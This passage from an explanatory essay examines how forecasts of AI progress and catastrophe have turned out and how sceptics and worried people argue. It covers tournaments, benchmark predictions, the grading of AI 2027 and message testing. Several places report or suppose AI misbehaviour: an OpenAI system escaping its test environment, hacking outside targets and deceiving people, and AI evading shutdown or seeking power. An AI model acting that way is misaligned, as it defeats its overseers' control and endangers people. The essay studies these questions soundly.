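Harms would replace the five stages with two, whether people build superintelligence and whether it goes well if they do. This removes the double counting between the safeguards and reduces almost the whole disagreement to one number, the chance of disaster if superintelligence is built. Harms thinks anyone who puts that chance below 5 percent is overconfident or uninformed, while the blogger's figures imply about 3 percent.

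## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Many forecasts about AI can now be checked, though nobody can yet check estimates of the chance that superintelligence would end in disaster. The results offer some evidence on whether people who rely on base rates predict AI better than people who reason from mechanisms. The evidence is indirect, because no study of AI forecasting has assigned some forecasters to each method. Researchers have mostly compared superforecasters with AI experts. Superforecasters are more used to starting from a base rate, as Tetlock advises, and experts know more about how AI works, but people in both groups reason in both ways.

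### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison took place in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they answered questions about the near and distant future, first alone and then in teams that debated the answers and recorded their reasons. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. It couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on distant questions it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers.

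According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent.

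Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. The format may be part of the reason. In the discussion below the announcement, one participant doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects, and another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by then.

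The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are probably more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues are. That could have raised their estimates of the risk.

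Some superforecasters used the outside view, at least loosely. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. But teams also gave reasons based on mechanisms, such as that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. The low estimates for extinction therefore can't be attributed to base rates alone.

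### Scoring the near-term questions

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concern benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

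| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters were further off every time. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the Olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. The four results shouldn't be multiplied together, though, because they aren't independent. Someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

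Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had recorded forecasts for the Olympiad a few months before the tournament. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Yudkowsky, who relies heavily on causal arguments, did best, but he too thought AI would probably not win gold by then.

The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology, so their advantage on AI may have come partly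 from general optimism about technology and not only from understanding the mechanisms.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though still not clearly better than continuing the trend.

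The success of these rules supports a very simple kind of outside view, but the questions suited them, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will do well on such questions but miss the occasional large change, which is what people most want to foresee.

Forecasts in an earlier contest on AI showed a similar pattern. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the superforecasters were furthest off. In the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus made the best forecasts. Steinhardt used his knowledge of machine learning,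 but anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so technical knowledge alone probably doesn't explain their success.

### The expert panel

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and a sample of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

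The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from such results that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those models had solved. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate on such problems anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent, so the test is too small to measure how far off the experts were. But forecasters had erred in the same direction on the three earlier benchmarks, and chance is a less plausible explanation for the whole series than for this one result.

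In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizons, using a stricter version that requires a model to succeed on 80 percent of tasks of a given length. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was close to both predictions with more than seven months left in the year.

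The panel's longer forecast looks odd beside the short one. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Together, the two forecasts imply that the horizon would more than double in eight months and then take three or four years to more than double again. The forecasters may have expected a slowdown for a reason such as a shortage of computing power, or they may have followed the recent trend for 2026 and been more cautious about later years.

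Superforecasters were less cautious than the experts about the eight-hour horizon, giving a median date of 2028. Their median date for AGI was also slightly earlier, 2047 compared with 2050, so on these questions the panel no longer divides as it did in 2022, when superforecasters were sceptical and experts were bolder. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, about twice as much as the experts had. Evidently, people who start from base rates can change their minds about AI when they see progress.

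The AGI dates depend on a demanding definition. An AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which both groups thought 80 percent likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent to remove the assumption lowers those chances to 40 and 60 percent, which puts the experts' overall median somewhere around 2057.

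A forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that people may have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who disagree about how well benchmarks measure that progress.

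Epoch AI was analysing a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, predicted developments in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for four benchmarks, in percentages, were fairly good:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55 | 88 | 81 |
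| Cybench (security competitions) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 73 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2 | 40 | 41 |

While the survey was open, a new OpenAI model, o3, raised the starting scores to about 72 percent on SWE-bench and 24 percent on FrontierMath, so some respondents had an easier task than the table suggests.

The same forecasters did much worse on two effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. Their enthusiasm about AI therefore didn't lead them to err in only one direction.

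Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. This result favours neither side of the dispute over timelines, but one year is too short to test a disagreement about later developments.

### A scenario written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose objections to the phrase "outside view" appeared earlier, took a very different approach to forecasting in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a detailed history of the coming years. He described a plausible 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to depart from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who later held the errors against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from 2021.

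Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the result with him. Several parts hold up very well:

- AI companies spent more than $100 million on training runs, and revenue grew quickly in 2023.
- The United States restricted chip exports to China, though in 2022 and not in 2024 as he wrote.
- Developers stopped relying only on bigger models and had them work for longer, write notes to themselves and divide tasks among several copies. Kokotajlo called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and people now call them agents.
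- Chatbots became common. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, which he now considers too low.

Some of his other predictions were wrong. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps, each with its own technology. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. In his story, developers produced agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but real developers used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

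Kokotajlo reasoned partly from cause and effect. He asked what someone could do next with a program that predicts text, and concluded that they would make it hold conversations, then reason at length, then act. But he also extrapolated the growth in model size that Ajeya Cotra had studied. His scenario is therefore good evidence that a person can foresee several years of AI development in some detail, but weaker evidence about which way of reasoning made that possible.

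Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario should also be compared with the ones nobody remembers. If fifty people had written such scenarios that year, one would probably look impressive now, and its author would be the one interviewed. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing exceptions, but Alexander worked on Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo's challenge to critics counts in his favour because it invites the comparison that would settle the matter. A fair test would collect everyone's scenarios before the outcome was known and have outsiders grade them.

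Collier asked Kokotajlo how far his past success should make her trust his newer, more extreme predictions. He answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", because the new scenario involves many more technical transitions than the old one. Collier said that at almost any moment in history, a person would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo agreed but said a forecaster still has to decide which trend to extrapolate, which is much like choosing a reference class.

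### Grading *AI 2027*

The newer scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming at a leading American company and then most of its research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. He also says that a vague story is more likely to come true but gives people less to examine.

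The group's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The results varied greatly by subject. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to only 74.5 percent by the middle of the year, well short of the predicted 85. AI also sped up research at AI companies less than predicted.

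The 65 percent figure depends on several choices. The group averaged the results within each subject first, so that the seven predictions about computation wouldn't dominate. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75 percent. The grade for time horizons depends on which of the group's forecasts is used. METR's 80 percent horizon grew slightly faster than in a central run of the group's forecasting model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

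At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would stretch to 32 months, and the year of takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects the growth of computation and research staff to slow, so it adjusted the dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030. A scenario that ran about one and a half times as fast as reality in its first year could therefore still be off by only a year or two, if its account of what happens next is correct. The grading doesn't test that account, because the period in which AI automates research had not begun.

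In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading, and that company valuations had caught up with it. The writer said the poor grade for AI's effect on research was mostly due to the group lowering its estimate of how large that effect had been in early 2025.

Other parts of the scenario were wrong or hard to judge. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the group now puts the real gap at no more than two months. The group also marked as correct many general descriptions, such as agents that impress people in demonstrations but often fail in practice, which an independent grader might have judged less generously.

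### Predictions that came too early

Counting only the forecasts that were too cautious would make bold forecasters look much better than they are. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several bold forecasts that failed. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous math problems with a million-dollar reward. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, using a definition based on proving theorems as well as he could. Kokotajlo told Collier that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also expected AGI by now.

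Yudkowsky's early record is worse. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would kill everyone by default. In 2001, he expected his own small institute to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. He based these predictions on arguments about mechanisms, and using a base rate for ambitious research projects would have corrected both. He has also underestimated AI progress, saying in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected from its approach.

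His early mistakes are a good reason to distrust a date that he, or anyone, derives from a chain of causal reasoning. They are weaker evidence about his present view of the danger, for which he mostly declines to give dates. But they show that he could be confident in an argument of this kind and be badly wrong, and a listener can reasonably take that into account.

Predictions of AGI's arrival date have also moved both ways. The Metaculus date that Sarma and colleagues tracked moved nearly four decades earlier between 2020 and early 2026. A forecaster who makes good use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, so such a large shift in one direction suggests that the early forecasts gave too little weight to rapid progress. It doesn't prove that they were wrong, because the newer date is also a forecast. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines,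 2023–2026* (2026) adds that a group's median can change when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

In the *AI 2027* group, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic all moved their forecast dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had become slightly earlier still. One would expect people responding to evidence to revise in both directions, but these revisions also show how little a year of results can settle.

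### Why capability forecasts say little about catastrophe

One common use of the outside view is to doubt rapid progress in AI because earlier excitement came to nothing. Since 2021, people who reasoned this way have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is evidence against this use. It isn't evidence against extending a measured trend, which did well in the tournament, and it doesn't show that detailed causal arguments give reliable dates for AGI.

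These results are even weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. One explanation is that people who disagreed about long-run risk gave similar answers to near-term questions, such as what benchmark scores AI would reach by 2025, and so were about equally accurate. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about AI in the next few years than about its risks.

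The predicted probabilities of extinction are also so low that survival would be only weak evidence about which forecasters were more accurate. An AI expert who gives a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 gives a 97 percent chance of avoiding it, and a superforecaster who gives 0.38 percent gives a 99.62 percent chance of avoiding it. If humanity does avoid it, the result will favour the superforecaster by only 1.03 to 1. The Olympiad question favoured the experts by almost four to one in three years.

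Some intermediate questions will be more informative. Tournament participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. But this question is again about capability. To learn about the danger, forecasters would need questions about how AI systems behave on which the two sides disagree, such as how often the systems evade human control once they are able to.

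Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Members of the public gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction when answering in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when answering in odds with different examples. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already formed an opinion and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested that at the time. If the wording changed the superforecasters' answers tenfold, it would matter more than their whole disagreement with the experts.

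Forecasts of capability can still affect estimates of danger indirectly. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause, of 1 percent, up from their estimate of 0.225 percent for AI alone. The experts went from 2 to 6 percent. A superforecaster who gave a low figure in 2022 mainly because AGI seemed far away should therefore give a higher one now. But even assuming AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters', and no benchmark score has tested the reasons for that difference.

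## Talking with sceptical audiences

Sceptics and people who worry about AI often talk past each other because they want different kinds of answer. Someone who asks why AI isn't like earlier scares wants a comparison with those scares, so explaining how training shapes an AI's goals doesn't answer the question, even if the explanation is correct. Citing the failure rate of past predictions is similarly unhelpful to someone who asks which step of an argument fails.

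### The same conversation twice

Suppose Marta, a retired engineer, asks Dev, who works on AI safety, why she should worry about AI when experts once predicted worldwide famine from overpopulation and chaos from the millennium bug. Dev explains that developers can train an AI to behave well without controlling what it ends up wanting, and that nearly any goal would give it a reason to stop people from switching it off. Marta says the people who predicted famine had detailed arguments too. Dev asks which step of his argument she rejects. She says she doesn't have to reject one, because arguments like this usually turn out to be wrong. Dev comes away thinking she is using the outside view to end the conversation, and she thinks he can't answer her question.

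Both complaints are fair. Dev never compared AI with anything, and Marta never said which predictions she was counting or how many had failed.

A conversation with a sceptic goes better if both people name a reference class, a mechanism and something that would change their mind. For example, Marta, a sceptic, uses expert warnings that a new technology would cause a worldwide disaster as her reference class. She can list ten, and none came true. Laplace's rule gives about an 8 percent chance that the next one will, but she puts the risk from AI at 2 percent because she expects engineers to find faults in weaker systems and fix them before stronger ones arrive. She would raise her estimate if independent testers caught AI systems evading shutdown and the developers still couldn't prevent it a year later.

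Dev first replies that programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, so the warning about it may have failed to come true partly because people listened. He thinks a better class is species that met a more capable one, though he admits that nobody designed those species. He then gives his mechanism in four steps: people will build AI systems that pursue goals; they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare; the systems will be capable enough to gain the power to achieve their goals; and AI will therefore control the future, in ways that are bad for people. He would lower his estimate considerably if much more capable systems went through years of determined testing without trying to gain power.

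Dev's four steps follow AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which lists objections beside each argument. One objection is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. Marta can now say she doubts the second step, because she thinks developers will learn from their mistakes. She and Dev still disagree, but they can investigate whether dangerous faults will show up early enough to fix.

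Comparing AI to other dangers can also cause problems. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* considers whether the comparison itself put some people off, since someone might think AI is very dangerous but less dangerous than nuclear war. The survey data couldn't show whether the comparison made anyone less concerned.

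### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute organised a much longer version of Marta and Dev's conversation. Its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the two sides together, as Karger and colleagues reported, so it tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes the collaboration.

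In April and May 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by other effective altruists. The project defined an "existential catastrophe" as human extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years.

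| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
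| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but the debate may have caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The groups mainly disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Expectations about when AI will match people at most intellectual work don't explain the remaining gap. Misunderstanding doesn't explain it either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

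Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had acquired dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects were weaker cruxes. The questions that would most change the concerned participants' estimates tended to be about research on controlling AI's goals, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power.

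The institute traced much of the disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting. So much of the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent seems to come from disagreement about which reference class to start from and how much weight to give a chain of reasoning.

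The results come from 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. It is also unclear how unusual the stalemate was. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. But some of those scholars had run new studies together, which isn't possible for a question about what happens by 2100.

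People may not need to share an estimate of the risk to agree on policy. Several sceptics considered their own figures worryingly high. One thought the same policies were needed whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. Someone trying to raise a sceptic's estimate from 1 to 20 percent may never find out that they already agree about what governments should do.

### How well AI experts know the arguments

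Some people who worry about AI think sceptics simply don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Of these, 63 percent had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea behind Dev's remark about the off switch: AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. (The abstract's claim that only 21 percent had heard of the idea is a slip. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

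Respondents who knew the vocabulary tended to be more worried. For example, 15 percent of those familiar with the term *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

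The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. AI safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample and could have produced most of that correlation alone. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. They also use these terms at work. If their familiarity with the term was about two standard deviations above everyone else's, a rough calculation gives a correlation of this size even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. People who are already worried may also join the field and learn its vocabulary there.

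Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including a restrained passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some respondents objected to the method of argument in their reading. One expert wrote that trends "cannot be used to predict the future" and considered even an appeal to a measured trend unscientific, though others regard such an appeal as the outside view.

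The survey also shows that sorting people into believers and sceptics can be misleading. 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Which messages move the public

AI safety advocates used to concentrate on persuading elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they now also pay popular video makers to reach the public. The campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. View counts don't measure how many people a video persuaded.

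A single written argument persuades few people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes a poll in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument that it might, and estimated again. In the main round, 65 percent gave the same answer, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

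The pollsters also gave some people a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, so an audience that calls an argument compelling may not have been persuaded of anything.

The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument for raising estimates. A reader suggested that the experts' figure would have reassured many respondents. The argument cited experts as giving human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5 percent, but respondents' starting estimates had a median of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent. The most effective arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control rather than a new and hostile kind of mind.

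Experts also failed to persuade some people in focus groups run by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment, hacked outside targets and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to people who had earlier dismissed them as conjecture.

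This resembles what the sceptical forecasters said in 2023, that demonstrations would move them more than theory. But Engagious had changed other parts of the script too. The new version admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction, which may have made listeners less likely to reject it for sounding strange. The two rounds also took place in different weeks, and Engagious didn't randomly assign people to a version. A larger experiment could change only the example. The policies Engagious tested, such as requiring companies to report incidents, had support even from people who didn't worry about catastrophe.

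Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want public pressure for AI regulation, so they were interested in whether people would act rather than whether they believed a claim. They suggest that existential risk did worst because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their experience. Other research supports each of these tendencies, but the message test doesn't show which explains the result.

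They also discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They argue that the film worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If this is right, even people who have never heard of the outside view want a precedent before they take a danger seriously.

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which messages about extinction increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. This is evidence that such messages don't distract individuals, but it doesn't show how they affect funding or regulators' attention.

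A live event had a larger effect than AI Impacts' written arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard bookshop event where Soares gave a talk and Greg Kestin then raised objections in conversation with him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and most didn't move. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the fifteen people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

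This audience had chosen to attend a talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him. The result is consistent with the idea that arguments persuade newcomers more than people who have heard them before, but it is weak evidence about sceptics who would never have come.

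### The passenger in the expensive suit

If citing a 5 percent estimate can reassure people, a moderate forecast from a respected organisation might do harm. Yudkowsky made this kind of charge against Open Philanthropy in December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He believed that before ChatGPT, it had put its money and reputation behind the views that AGI was probably at least thirty years away and that the chance of AI ruining humanity's future was 10 percent or lower. His examples were Cotra's median date of 2050 and Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent. He thought these views had drowned out more accurate warnings.

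Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a steamship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are beginning to listen. Then a passenger in a much more expensive suit announces that, by expert analysis, there is a 10 percent chance the ship could take on enough water to sink as early as next week and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of harms that deserve attention, such as many passengers having to swim. Yudkowsky therefore saw conceding a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036 as part of the damage rather than a defence.

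He had invited people to contradict him, and several did. A commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that thirty years and 10 percent roughly described the organisation's views in 2020, but denied that it had set out to promote them. The commenter said that it published its reports to inform debate, and that the reports didn't all agree. Davidson's priors implied much later dates than Cotra's model, and a later report by Davidson implied earlier ones. The commenter also recalled working at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded and asking a member of Open Philanthropy's staff for their view on a question. The staff member refused to answer because they didn't want researchers to adopt the funder's opinions.

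Another commenter argued that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than the ones Yudkowsky listed, partly because staff thought they could influence those scenarios most. In 2016 Karnofsky had written that a greater than 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036 was an important reason for giving the subject such high priority.

Yudkowsky answered that this matters only if fewer people would have prepared without that passenger. He thinks it was ChatGPT that made people listen, and that Open Philanthropy's influence afterwards was strongly harmful. He also suspects that a funder that mostly doesn't expect disaster will attract researchers who tell it what it wants to hear.

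The commenters disagreed about whether 10 percent is still reasonable. The commenter with inside knowledge thought it was, because little evidence about ruin has appeared since. Another, who otherwise defended Open Philanthropy, considered people who put the risk at only about 10 percent "biased beyond hope". The charge about dates looks too broad when applied to effective altruists in Oxford. A researcher who collected forecasts from eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 reports that the middle of their median dates was 2034.

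The ship story is a poor guide to who was right, because it assumes that the ship is sinking. A passenger who has looked at the damage and believes the chance of sinking is 10 percent has no better figure to announce. Most people would go to the lifeboats if they heard that figure, so if they stay seated, the fault lies in the speaker's calm tone or failure to say what people should do about a 10 percent chance. Ezra Karger, who worked on the 2022 tournament, defends publishing such numbers because he thinks reference probabilities make disagreements easier to discuss, even if the probabilities turn out to be wrong.

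A commenter's recollection in the thread supports Yudkowsky's complaint better than the ship does. The commenter described a private talk in 2018 by people who advised Open Philanthropy on AI. The speakers wanted to take early dates seriously but asked listeners to keep this confidential, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, the public was hearing later dates than some insiders believed. Nobody in the thread produced evidence of how much the published reports changed outsiders' views.

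### Discounting and exaggeration

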